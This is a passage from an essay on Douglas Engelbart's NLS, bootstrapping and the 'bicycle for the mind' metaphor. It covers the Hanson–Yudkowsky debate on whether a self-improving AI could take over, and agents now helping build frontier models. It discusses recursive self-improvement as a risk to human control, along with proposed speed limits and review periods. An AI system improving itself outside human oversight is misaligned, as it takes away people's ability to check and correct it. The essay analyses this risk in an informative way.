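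In a conference paper on computer terminals, Engelbart (1973) gave similar reasons for keeping the mouse. It stays where the user leaves it, lets people shift their posture during long sessions, and works on a desk covered with papers and coffee cups. He did not think it was necessarily the best solution. He estimated that selecting something on the screen took as much effort as three to six keyset strokes, and he thought a skilled typist who selected text from the keyboard might be faster and more accurate than someone with a mouse and keyset.

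Later evidence for the mouse was better. Card, English and Burr (1978), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, found it the fastest of four devices and the least prone to error. They also compared their times with Fitts's law, which says that the time needed to hit a target rises with the logarithm of the ratio of its distance to its width. With the mouse, times rose at close to the rate other researchers had found for other hand-eye tasks, so the mouse was hardly slowing people down, and a better pointing device could not save them much time.

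The laboratory also studied how people learned the keyset. Engelbart and English estimated that it became worthwhile after about five hours of practice. In another experiment, Engelbart and a colleague used the keyset to test whether a computer could teach a physical skill. The results provided little evidence about computer teaching, because people learned the keyset easily whatever method they used.

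### What nobody measured

None of these experiments tested whether people solved hard problems better with NLS. Selecting an X more quickly contributes at most a little to any of the six improvements in Engelbart's definition of augmentation. His hypothesis that small improvements would combine into large ones most needed testing.

Engelbart had even suggested how to test whether his tools made people more effective. He started with programmers partly because their effectiveness is easier to compare than that of most people who solve complex problems, since a program either works or does not. The laboratory could have given similar programming problems to people with NLS and to equally experienced people with ordinary tools, then counted each group's working programs. It could also have asked both groups to explain their designs afterwards, to see which group understood its designs better.

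A fair comparison would still have been difficult. The system kept changing, its users needed months to become good at it, and the problems Engelbart cared about could last for years. The researchers were also their own subjects, and they gained experience while their tools improved, so the two effects would have been hard to separate. Their long descriptions of how NLS had changed their working habits are useful, but they had spent years building the system and were not the best judges of whether it made them think better.

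### Tricycles and training

Engelbart (1961), *Computers and the Challenges of Man*, compared computers with cars. He doubted that anyone in the early days of the car would have believed ordinary people could learn to drive in heavy traffic, and he thought computer makers were underestimating their users in the same way. By 1973 he was openly arguing against the emphasis on systems that are easy to learn. He wrote that greater efficiency justifies extra training for operations people perform constantly, even if the commands are too short to suggest their meaning. He expected serious users to need something like years of special training.

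A better-known version of the argument compares tricycles with bicycles. Third Bit's *A Useful Quotation* (2007) has Engelbart saying that if ease of use were the only valid criterion, "people would stick to tricycles and never try bicycles". The page gives no source, and no first-hand one has turned up. But Engelbart certainly made the comparison. In a transcript in Traction Software's *Tricycles vs. Training Wheels*, he asks how anyone moves from a tricycle to a bicycle, which is "very unnatural and very hard to learn" by comparison. Techdirt's *Doug Engelbart Wants To Tackle More Complex Issues* (2004) quotes him complaining that simplified products were like "keeping everyone on tricycles". But in a talk that TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart* reports, he described the tricycle as a sensible first stage, followed by training wheels and then a real bicycle.

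The case for ease of use came largely from Xerox PARC, the copier company's research center, which opened in Palo Alto in 1970. Several of Engelbart's staff moved there and took NLS with them. *Designing Interactions*, a history of interface design, describes demonstrations of PARC's version as impressively fast, with a businesslike clatter of keys. But Tim Mott, who worked for a textbook publisher that Xerox owned, saw the system and decided that the publisher's editors would never use it. He asked editors to sit at a blank screen and act out how they would correct a manuscript, then designed a new program, Gypsy, with PARC researcher Larry Tesler.

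Tesler objected mainly to modes, states in which the same key does different things. In a system like NLS, pressing D might insert a letter or begin a deletion, and a user who forgot which mode it was in could do real damage. In Gypsy, typing always inserted text. To delete a word, the user selected it and then gave the command, as most people do now. Tesler later took these ideas to Apple. In a talk on morrick.me, he says people loved the Apple II but took a long time to learn it, so the company wanted its next machine, the Lisa, to be very easy to use.

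The two sides were partly thinking of different users. Suppose the keyset takes five hours to learn and then saves a tenth of a person's time at the screen. Someone who works at a console for six hours a day recovers those five hours in less than two working weeks, while someone who uses a computer for an hour a week needs almost a year. Engelbart was designing for the daily user, but Apple had to sell the Lisa and the Macintosh to the occasional one, who would also have to decide whether to bother learning before knowing what the machine was good for. The reply to Engelbart, as 99% Invisible puts it, is that without people like Steve Jobs, perhaps only a few people would be riding bicycles and everyone else would be too intimidated to get on.

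One compromise is to make a system easy at first and let people discover faster methods later. Most programs do this with keyboard shortcuts, but many people never discover them or never bother to use them. This fits Engelbart's worry that people who start on tricycles will stay on them, though it may also mean that most people do not much mind using slower methods.

Alan Kay, who did much to develop PARC's windows and menus, told Schuster (1994), in *A bicycle for the mind, redux*, that what students need to do with computers is not necessarily user friendly and should challenge them. He complained that companies sold computers like cars, as machines that do as much as possible for people who don't understand how they work. Engelbart had also used cars as an example, but to argue that people will accept a lot of training for a machine that is worth it.

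The tricycle comparison only partly fits NLS. A bicycle is visibly faster than a tricycle, so the effort of learning to ride one needs no defense. An expert in NLS was also visibly faster at editing, which might justify the training for someone who edits all day. But Engelbart wanted years of training to improve people's thinking, and the laboratory had no measurements to show that it did.

### Losing staff and money

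In the late 1960s the laboratory was well funded. *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Evans, 1969) reports on a two-year contract worth $1,515,222. Most of the laboratory's support came from ARPA, whose funding dwindled during the 1970s. In 1977 SRI sold the commercial rights to NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Engelbart moved to Tymshare with NLS and worked there until 1984.

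A change in government priorities helps to explain why the laboratory lost its funding. In 1969 Congress required military research money to go to projects with a direct military purpose, and ARPA's managers began asking for practical results. Robert Taylor, who had supported Engelbart at ARPA, left the agency that year and was soon recruiting researchers for PARC. The laboratory began losing staff before it lost its funding. English was already at PARC when Engelbart published his 1973 paper, and ARPA was still paying for the laboratory then.

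The people who left had other reasons. PARC had plenty of money and was building small computers for individual use, while Engelbart's group still depended on one large shared machine. Engelbart said in 1973 that having some computing power in the terminal was obviously valuable, but he was more interested in how people would work together than in giving each of them a separate computer. Some former colleagues also found him hard to work for, because he kept changing the system and experimenting with how the group organized itself, while they wanted to finish something that other people could use.

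NLS was also hard to pass on to outsiders. Engelbart and English had acknowledged in 1968 that it would reflect the needs of its builders, a team of computer system developers. They hoped to pass on the whole system or parts of it. Engelbart later blamed the market, saying that being easy to learn had become "a god to follow".

All of these things probably contributed, but the order of events suggests that the departures did more early damage than the cuts. Losing its chief engineer left the laboratory less able to show ARPA something new. Apple's Macintosh, released in 1984, came with a one-button mouse and no keyset.

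## Bootstrapping: using better tools to build better tools

Engelbart's laboratory used each version of NLS to write the plans and programs for the next. He had intended to work this way since 1962, when he recommended in the last part of his report that researchers build tools for their own work and then use them to build the next ones, so that each round of research would go faster than the one before. He wrote of a research group "lifting itself by the bootstraps up the scale of intellectual capability". This method is called bootstrapping, after the old joke about people lifting themselves off the ground by their own boots.

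### Programmers first

To test whether redesigning people's tools and methods would make them more effective, Engelbart needed a particular kind of work to improve. He chose computer programming and gave nine reasons. Some concerned the convenience of experiments. A programmer can work alone on a large, realistic problem with little reference material. Programs also follow exact rules of grammar and meaning, so even a 1962 computer could do useful things with them, but not with a lawyer's brief. Other reasons concerned what would happen after the experiments. Programmers already had computers at work and were used to formal methods, so a new system would seem less strange to them than to most people.

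The ninth reason shaped the rest of the plan. Research on augmentation involves a lot of programming, so a better tool for programmers would speed up the research that had produced it. Engelbart called this "regenerative", a word radio engineers use for a circuit that feeds part of an amplifier's output back into its input to strengthen the signal. The researchers themselves had the kind of complex problems their tools were meant to help with. He suggested letting a group of four to six people work freely, and telling them to get good at whatever programming "you find you have to do in your research".

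The group would start with simple ways of writing and changing text on a screen and work up to programming. Engelbart wanted them to have a computer always ready, even though it would be idle most of the time. It could run other people's batch jobs, but had to drop them whenever a researcher needed it. He suggested the group might build programs that answer questions about other programs, or put descriptive cues inside a program to help the computer find the right part and perhaps modify it. He also imagined "super-compilers", with which a programmer and a computer would together work out exactly what a program should do and then get it into a programming language, and coding agents now do much of this.

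Engelbart had originally wanted controlled experiments, with trained subjects and careful records. By the time he wrote the report, the prospect of regeneration, or using improved tools to build better ones, had persuaded him to ask only for enough formal method to recognize an improvement and to tell which of two competing changes was worth more. He expected that if the group was making progress, its members would notice that they could build programs, or find the faults in unfamiliar ones, faster. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time for more rigorous scientific methods. He compared the early tools to rough scaffolding that the researchers would climb quickly to look around. They might find that some of their first ideas were wrong, and building roughly meant they would waste less time on those ideas.

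This helps to explain why the laboratory measured so little. The researchers thought their gains were obvious, so Engelbart's rule never required them to check. His approach is reasonable for finding very large gains but poor for detecting modest ones, since people can feel faster without being faster, as later experiments on programmers found. This weakness matters more for bootstrapping than for other research, because a group can't tell whether the loop is working unless it knows whether the last round of tools helped.

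### From the laboratory to everyone else

Once the hypothesis had reasonable support, Engelbart wanted to divide the program into two activities. The toolmakers would have the best equipment available and build tools only for researchers, including themselves. The delivery group would turn the results into systems that people, starting with programmers, could use in ordinary workplaces at a realistic cost. The toolmakers would study what slowed down the researchers in both groups, and the delivery group would study its future customers.

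The first general product was to be CAUG-I, for "Computer Augmentation System" (pronounced "cog-one"). It would contain a basic kit for organizing arguments, plans and files, and a toolmaker's kit for extending the basic one, so a biologist who bought it could do some bootstrapping too. Joe already works like this in the fictional demonstration. Once he gets better at structuring arguments, he can "turn right around" and use that ability to improve how he structures them.

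Engelbart suspected that by then the hardest problem might be getting people to adopt the new techniques for society's most critical problems. His laboratory had great trouble passing NLS on to outsiders, and bootstrapping probably made this worse because each round fitted the tools more closely to the people who had built them. The delivery group was supposed to correct for this, but it would have received its designs from the toolmakers.

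### Doing, improving, and improving how to improve

In later papers and talks, including a 1992 paper on high-performance organizations, Engelbart sorted an organization's work into three levels. A is its ordinary business, B is improving how it does A, and C is improving how it does B. In a car factory, assembling cars is A work. Redesigning the assembly line so each car takes fewer hours to build is B work. C work might mean finding out why the last five redesigns took two years each and setting up a trial line where engineers can test a change in a week.

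A made-up example shows why C work attracts so little money. Suppose a factory makes 100 cars a day. With B work, it raises its daily output by 5 cars every year and reaches 150 after ten years. If it also does C work, the yearly increase grows by one car each year, so the factory adds 5, then 6, then 7, and reaches 195 after ten years. But after three years it makes only 118 cars a day with C work, compared with 115 without it, and it has been paying for the C work from the start. A manager who has to show results in three years would be sensible to skip it.

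Engelbart proposed that organizations share the cost. Competing car makers will not show each other their new models, but they might discuss how to run a trial line, because C work is so far from the product. He called groups that cooperate this way networked improvement communities. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching later used the idea to organize American colleges that wanted more students to pass remedial mathematics. The colleges reported much better results, but they had also redesigned the courses, so it is hard to say how much the network contributed.

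Bootstrapping connects the levels when one tool is useful at all of them. At SRI, a researcher could use NLS to write an ordinary report, write the code for a better NLS, and record which changes to NLS had been worth making. An improvement to the editor would help with all three tasks. In 2008, two writers argued about how much it would help with the second and third.

### Why Engelbart did not pull ahead

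Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, were then sharing a blog. They disagreed about whether a small AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools would improve one another in a rapid burst, until it could more or less take over the world. Engelbart had no such ambition, but Hanson thought he had come closer than anyone to having the ingredients. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson's argument goes roughly like this:

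1. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers made it possible to build tools that improve one another, and he knew in some detail what those tools would look like.
2. He led a skilled team that worked on exactly this.
3. The team still came nowhere near displacing anybody. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools.
4. A shortage of big ideas does not explain this. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had traveled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.
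5. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them.
6. A small team of AIs, or a single AI, that set out to improve itself would be in much the same position. Anyone who expects it to take over has to say why it would succeed where UberTool would not.

The fifth step fits what happened at Xerox PARC, where Tim Mott learned things from textbook editors that he would not have learned from a faster version of NLS. The third step has weaker support. Nobody measured how productive the laboratory was, and it lost people and money before the experiment was finished. Still, a group that had become ten times as productive would presumably have found it easier to keep its funding.

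Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's loop had been weak but explained it differently, comparing it to an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. A compiler that rewrites itself may run 50% faster, but it then finds the same improvements as before, so the process stops after one round. A new tool's value for bootstrapping therefore depends on how much better it makes people at inventing the next tool, and that improvement may be much smaller than the time savings.

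Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools improved very little of the work of thinking. Most of that work happens in parts of the mind that people cannot observe. A writer notices the trouble of retyping a page, but not the mental processes that produce a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, a text editor that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small group relies mostly on technical progress made elsewhere. If it produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by half a percent.

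Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. For tools, k would be the next gain as a fraction of the last one. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to the first gain divided by (1 − k). A first gain of 20% then leads to a total gain of about 22% if k is 0.1, and 200% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

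Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a tool that was itself a mind. Such a tool could take over more and more of the work that would otherwise take thousands of engineers, and k could be much higher. This was his real disagreement with Hanson, who would expect even an artificial mind to depend on small insights from many other people. Yudkowsky thought it might produce those insights itself.

Neither argument rests on much evidence. Hanson had one historical case, and Yudkowsky's percentages were invented to make a point. Yudkowsky also admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper, and had read only the first portions of it when he first changed his mind about Engelbart. That may be why he discussed cutting and pasting and said little about language and methodology, which Engelbart hoped would change how people think. A loop that is too slow to help one laboratory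 can still matter a great deal. For decades, the chip industry has designed each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one.

### How much faster would the work go?

Some simple arithmetic, which is only an illustration, helps to test both arguments. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and three of those weeks go on tasks that a new tool makes ten times faster. Those three weeks shrink to 0.3, but the other seven stay as they were. The project now takes 7.3 weeks, so the work goes 1.37 times faster. In general, if tools speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by a factor of

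1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the result for three values of p. It also gives the result if a second tool makes the same tasks ten times faster again, and the limit if they took no time.

| Share of work the tools speed up | After one tenfold gain | After a second tenfold gain | If those tasks took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times faster | 1.42 | 1.43 |
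| 85% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

At 30%, there is little left to gain after one round. Even if the second tool is as good as the first, it saves less than two days, because almost all the remaining time goes on tasks it does not speed up. Yudkowsky's compiler has the same limit. For the gains to continue, each round has to speed up a new kind of task.

Licklider estimated that 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation. If that was typical, and if NLS had made all of it ten times faster, Engelbart's group would have worked more than four times as fast as other people, a difference outsiders would have noticed without an experiment. More likely, NLS sped up a much smaller share. It was very good at rearranging text, but most of Licklider's preparation consisted of finding, converting and plotting data.

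Hanson's argument holds up even if the share was 90%. Suppose the tools that Engelbart's group needed depended on a thousand small insights a year, and the group supplied one of them. Working 5.3 times as fast, it would supply about five, and the total would rise from 1,000 to 1,004. But the argument depends entirely on the group being small compared with everybody else. If it supplied half of the insights, the same speedup would raise the total to about 3,150.

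### The loop at AI companies

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running a finished model. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on their agents, whereas in 1962 Engelbart had to argue for letting a computer sit idle while somebody thought.

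Longer tasks still take more supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, from January to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in at least once.

Suppose, for illustration, that tasks of two to four hours make up half of an OpenAI researcher's work, that the researcher hands all of them to agents, and that each success saves the whole time. In March, agents would have removed 11.5% of the work, making research 1.13 times as fast as without them. In October, they would have removed 23%, making it 1.3 times as fast, so it would be a mistake to conclude that research at OpenAI now goes almost twice as fast. The actual speedup could be lower, because people have to check the results and fix failures. It could also be higher, because a researcher can run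 many agents at once and try ideas that would not have been worth a day of anyone's time.

The same caution applies to a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If writing code was 30% of the work, and all the extra code is useful, an eightfold gain would make the work as a whole about 1.36 times faster. If writing code was 90% of the work, the whole would be 4.7 times faster.

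So a lot depends on the tasks that agents cannot yet do well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* names one in its title, but leaves open whether AI would have to master it before it could improve itself without people. The paper also notes that nobody recognized some earlier bottlenecks until they mattered. For example, it was not clear how important it would be to have good training environments, where models practice tasks and learn from the results, until these turned out to be useful. Recognizing their importance seems like one of Hanson's small insights, or perhaps a fairly large one.

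But Engelbart meant each round of his loop to produce more capable people, with new concepts, methods and skills as well as new tools, whereas each round at an AI company produces a more capable model. The researchers may learn a good deal too, but the next round can go faster even if they do not.

This removes some of the limits that held Engelbart back. His users needed months to become good at NLS, whereas thousands of copies of a new model can start work on the day it is ready. NLS also left the thinking to people, so it could speed up only the rest of the work, however good it became. A language model can do some of the thinking, and each new model may be able to do more of it, which would move the work down the table from 30% toward 90%. This is at least part of Yudkowsky's exception. Hanson's objection is also weaker if many agents can test small improvements by themselves, although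 they will not discover what annoys a textbook editor without involving one.

It also removes a safeguard. The people who built NLS used it all day, so they soon noticed if a change had made it worse. When agents write much of the code for a new model and monitor its training, people have to judge work that they did not do and may only partly understand. Anthropic calls the end point recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it would increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

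Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

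A two-week wait may not slow the loop much, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose a new model would make their work 1.2 times faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 15. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose 7 days in a two-week wait and 45 in a 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows research only a little while each model is slightly more useful than the last, and slows it more as the gains from each new model grow. It also gives people two weeks to examine a model before it helps to build another.

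## The "bicycle for the mind" and what it claims

Engelbart explained in a long report how tools could make people better at thinking. Steve Jobs made the point with a single comparison he took from a magazine article about bicycles, calling the computer a "bicycle for the mind." The article's figures support a more precise claim than the famous phrase conveys.

### What a bicycle saves

Wilson (1973), in *Bicycle Technology*, told the history of the bicycle for readers of Scientific American and compared the energy that animals and machines use to travel. Wilson measured this in calories per gram of body weight per kilometer, which allows a fair comparison between large and small travelers. A person walking uses about 0.75, which is reasonably good but worse than a horse, a salmon or a jet transport. The same person on a bicycle uses about 0.15 and goes three or four times as fast. By this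 measure, the cyclist used the least energy of all the animals and machines on Wilson's chart.

These are small calories, and a thousand of them make one kilocalorie, the unit on food labels. For a person who weighs 70 kg (70,000 grams) and travels 10 km:

- walking takes 0.75 × 70,000 × 10 = 525,000 calories, or 525 kilocalories;
- cycling takes 0.15 × 70,000 × 10 = 105,000 calories, or 105 kilocalories.

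The 10 km walk takes two hours at 5 km an hour, and the ride takes 30 to 40 minutes. The cyclist could go 50 km on the energy the walker spends on 10 km. The 0.15 figure cannot hold at every speed, though, because wind resistance rises with the square of the air's speed relative to the rider. A cyclist riding at 12 miles an hour into a 6-mile-an-hour wind meets nine times the resistance of one riding at the same speed with that wind behind.

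A bicycle has no engine, so it saves energy only by reducing waste. Muscles use energy whenever they are tense, even if nothing moves, which is why standing is tiring. A walker's legs hold the body up, lift and lower it at every step, and keep starting and stopping, and they lose some energy each time a foot hits the ground. A cyclist sits down, so the legs no longer carry the body. The feet turn in a smooth circle, the thighs (the strongest muscles in the body) supply most of the power, and the leg going down pushes the other one up.

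A bicycle lets more of the rider's own energy go into moving forward. It does not amplify anything in Ashby's sense, because it has no reservoir of energy like the coal that powers his crane.

### Jobs and the condor

Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’*, describes a talk from about 1980 in which Jobs starts to make the bicycle comparison but "doesn't quite drive it home". A fuller early version appears in Siegel's *summing up 82*. There Jobs recalls a study, which he believes was in Scientific American, that ranked species by how little energy they use to get from one point to another. The condor came first, and humans were about a third of the way down. But when someone tested a man on a bicycle, he was "twice as efficient as the condor". Jobs called the personal computer a "21st century bicycle" because it could amplify "a certain part of our inherent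 intelligence".

By 1990, Jobs was telling a bigger version of the story. In a film about the Library of Congress, transcribed in The Marginalian's *Steve Jobs on Why Computers Are Like a Bicycle for the Mind* (2011), he said the cyclist "blew the condor away" and called the computer "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds", without the earlier reference to a certain part of our intelligence.

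Jobs remembered the main result correctly, but he seems to have added the condor himself. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth, who quotes a 1981 version in The Third Hemisphere's *Silicon Valley’s Mythology of Human Amplification*, found no condor in Wilson's article. Reed's *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* reprints the chart and reports that the condor was not on it. Jobs was right that somebody had added the cyclist to an existing list, since Wilson's caption credits all the other points to data compiled by Vance Tucker of Duke University. But in 1990 he wrongly said that the winning animal used the least energy to move a kilometer. The chart shows energy use relative to body weight, and a fly uses far less energy in total than any large bird.

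Jobs also left out the motorized machines on the chart. Requarth points out that these included jet fighters, helicopters and cars, all of which can go much farther than a bicycle. Jobs could have compared the computer to any of them, but he chose the bicycle, which runs on the rider's own effort.

Apple used the comparison in its advertising, including a two-page advertisement in Scientific American that quoted Jobs. Reed mentions another, in the Wall Street Journal in 1980, that included the condor. Jobs also tried to rename the Macintosh project after the bicycle. Jef Raskin had named the project after his favorite kind of apple, but had to take an extended leave in February 1981. According to Andy Hertzfeld, who worked on the Macintosh and whose account appears in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012), Jobs and his colleague Rod Holt then decided to change the name, partly to distance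 the project from Raskin. Holt ordered everyone to call it "Bicycle" and for a few weeks told off anyone who forgot. After about a month, Elmer-DeWitt relates, he gave up, saying, "It's only a code name, anyway." The bicycle survived in the logo of the Apple University Consortium.

There is no good evidence that Jobs got the idea from Engelbart. Jobs credited Scientific American, which he did read. At 25, he appeared in an advertisement for the magazine with the line "I learn when I read SCIENTIFIC AMERICAN." The documented link between the two men is the mouse, which, according to 99% Invisible, Jobs first saw on a visit to Xerox PARC in 1979. Engelbart's tricycle comparison was about learning, while Jobs's bicycle comparison was about energy. Both men spoke of amplifying intelligence, but that idea had been in print since Ashby, so Jobs could have got it from many other sources.

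### Four claims about a rider and a machine

Jobs said that a computer amplifies an ability people already have. Anyone who takes the bicycle seriously is also committed to some more specific claims:

- The rider supplies the power. The person does the thinking, and the computer only reduces the wasted effort.
- The rider steers. The person chooses the destination and every turn on the way.
- Riding must be learned. The tool is of little use to someone who has not practiced.
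- The machine fits the human body. Its design suits what people do well and the pace at which they do it.

A spreadsheet, a search engine and a language model meet these claims to very different degrees.

**Power.** The spreadsheet program VisiCalc was one of the main reasons to buy an Apple II. An Apple advertisement from the early 1980s gives the example of a product whose manufacturing cost rises by four percent instead of three. If 200 figures in a company's budget depend on that cost, recalculating them by hand at 20 seconds each takes more than an hour. VisiCalc does it in seconds. The computer does all the arithmetic, but the owner had to work out which figures depend on the cost and how, and still has to decide what to do about the answer. So even in 1980, the first claim, that the user supplies the power, was true only of the reasoning, and Jobs's early wording about "a certain part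 of our intelligence" was more accurate than the slogan.

With a search engine, the machine's share is larger. By Ashby's measure, picking one page out of a billion takes about 30 bits of selection. An engine that shows ten results has done nearly 27 of those bits, with some guidance from the search words, and leaves the person a little over three. The person still has to read and understand the page. A language model can take over the reading and the reasoning too. Someone can write an argument and ask the model to find its weakest step, or ask the model to write the argument. The first claim therefore describes one way of using a language model, and a person can switch to the other mid-conversation.

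The Doug Engelbart Institute's *How Doug Engelbart taught kids to ride a bike* explains that steering also keeps a bicycle upright. Whenever the rider feels the bicycle start to tilt, they turn the handlebars in the same direction, usually without noticing.

Like a bicycle, a spreadsheet goes only where its user directs it, but a mistake can go unnoticed because a total that leaves out a row looks like any other total. A search engine takes over some of the steering by ranking results. With a language model, the user typically states a goal and the model chooses most of the steps, of which an agent may take hundreds. In Engelbart's terms, a cyclist keeps the executive capability at every level, down to turning the handlebars, whereas an agent's user may keep it only at the top level. The agent also keeps working when nobody is watching, so inattention has no immediate consequence for the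 user.

**Learning.** Jobs never emphasized this claim much. According to 99% Invisible, he wanted customers to figure out how to use an Apple computer within minutes of trying it in a store. A spreadsheet takes practice because the user has to write formulas. A search engine takes very little, and a language model seems to take none. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that "we finally have a technology that understands us, not the other way around" (Liedtke and Ortutay, 2023, *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella sets record straight on AI in Biden summit*).

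Two years later, Nadella was less sure. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes his idea of a "model overhang", in which models have abilities that people have not yet learned to use. Both statements can be true, since a tool can be easy to start using and hard to use well. But learning to use it well may be slow. Engelbart taught his children to ride without training wheels, because training wheels hide the connection between tilting and steering that a beginner needs to feel. Similarly, a model's fluent answer may make it hard for a beginner to tell whether the question was a bad one.

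Wilson thought the bicycle suited the body about as well as a machine could. It uses the right muscles in the right motion, at 60 to 80 turns of the pedals a minute, and gears let the rider keep that pace on hills and in the wind. This fit took time to achieve. On the French velocipede of 1863, the pedals were fixed to the front wheel, and one turn carried the rider perhaps 10 feet, compared with 16 or more on a modern bicycle.

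A spreadsheet fits its users well because it has the rows and columns they already used on paper, and it waits after each answer. A search engine also waits, but its users have to type odd fragments of language. A language model accepts ordinary sentences, which seem to suit people best, but it can write much faster than they can read. If it writes a 5,000-word report in a minute, a person reading 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read it, and longer to check it. That is like a bicycle whose pedals turn twenty times faster than the rider's legs. People can slow the model down by asking for one step at a time, but they have to think of doing so.

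### One person, one computer

In an H-LAM/T system, the bicycle is an artifact and learning to ride it is training. Jobs's comparison leaves out Engelbart's other two augmentation means, language and methodology. A cyclist needs no new concepts, but people with spreadsheets began to think in "what if" questions, which few would have asked when each one took an hour of arithmetic. A bicycle gets someone to the shops sooner, but it doesn't help them decide whether to go or which errand to do first, which are matters of methodology.

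The comparison also involves only one person, which was deliberate or at least suited Apple. In the Scientific American advertisement, Jobs complains that companies had designed earlier computers for groups and corporations, and gives Apple's principle as "one person, one computer". Engelbart, by contrast, wanted to raise what he called Collective IQ. List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End* quotes him defining it as a community's capability for dealing with complex, urgent problems. TidBITS called an early Macintosh, with one user and no connection to other machines, "almost antithetical" to some of his core ideas.

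Cycling was much less solitary than Jobs's metaphor suggests. Wilson's article, which contains the chart, also describes how British cyclists formed a touring club in 1878 and, with a roads association, successfully pressed for better roads. Women who took up cycling adopted more practical clothes, and Wilson thought the new freedom played a significant part in the early women's movement. The machine, the roads and the customs changed together, as Engelbart said would happen with computers.

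### Steam engines, trains and e-bikes

Jobs's comparison fits language models so loosely that people have proposed replacements for it. These replacements make different claims about what the person does, though people sometimes present them as updates.

At a software developers' conference in May 2023, Nadella outlined a history of computing that began with Bush and Licklider and included Engelbart's 1968 demonstration. He called Jobs's metaphor beautiful, then said that with the launch of ChatGPT "we went from the bicycle to the steam engine", according to the transcript in Stratechery's *Windows and the AI Platform Shift*. Requarth quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who also writes that AI multiplies the human brain much as steam engines "once amplified muscle power".

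The steam engine comparison drops the first claim, because coal supplies the power, and the fourth, because engineers build a steam engine to suit the load rather than a person's legs. Whether it also drops the claim about steering depends on whether the user is a locomotive's driver or one of its many passengers, and Nadella did not say which he meant. A rider presumably could steer the bicycle that the French inventor Pierre Michaux fitted with a steam engine in 1869.

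Nadella called the change an upgrade, and the engine is more powerful, but the bicycle still uses less energy per gram per kilometer, the measure on Wilson's chart. The best argument for the engine is that some places are too far to reach by pedaling. Wilson quotes the inventor Hiram P. Maxim, who thought that the bicycle made people want to travel long distances independently but could not take them far enough, so they turned to the car. Wilson wondered, 36 years after Maxim wrote this, whether the car was as good an answer as it had once seemed.

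Requarth's essay, which RealClearBooks lists as *Why AI Is a Train, Not a Bicycle*, responds to the steam engine metaphor. Requarth accepts the metaphor but describes the user as a passenger on the train, and quotes an 1878 cyclist who wrote that on a bicycle "you are traveling, not being traveled". A passenger supplies no power, doesn't steer and has nothing to learn, so the first three claims of the bicycle metaphor don't apply to the train, and at most a comfortable seat remains from the fourth. Requarth objects that Nadella and Khosla still call this amplification when the engine has replaced the ability it is supposed to amplify.

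His main example comes from a study by Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs of Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic. The hunters spent years learning to navigate by snowdrifts, wind and thousands of place names. They had adopted rifles and snowmobiles without much alarm, because they still needed to know the land. Satellite navigation, which arrived in the mid-1990s, let people travel successfully while knowing almost nothing about it. During one search in a blizzard, an elder realized the device was leading the party straight toward dangerous ice, and took over.

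This is a good example, but it supports a slightly different conclusion from Requarth's. The elders accepted the snowmobile, although it supplies all the power and so is much closer to a train than to a bicycle. They objected to losing the navigation. If they were right, the second claim is more important than the first, and a person can safely hand over much of the effort while still working out the route. Requarth also values the effort itself because it strengthens the cyclist. But a cyclist covers 10 km on a fifth of the walker's energy, so the bicycle removes most of the exercise from any given trip, and cyclists get it back only if they ride farther.

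The train comparison is also weak because a train runs on rails to a timetable, while a language model will go almost anywhere its user asks. A taxi might be a better comparison. The passenger chooses the destination and the driver chooses the route. Some passengers eventually learn the city by watching the streets and asking questions, while others look at their phones. Requarth allows for this in a footnote that lists ways of using a model that preserve learning, such as asking it to explain an idea.

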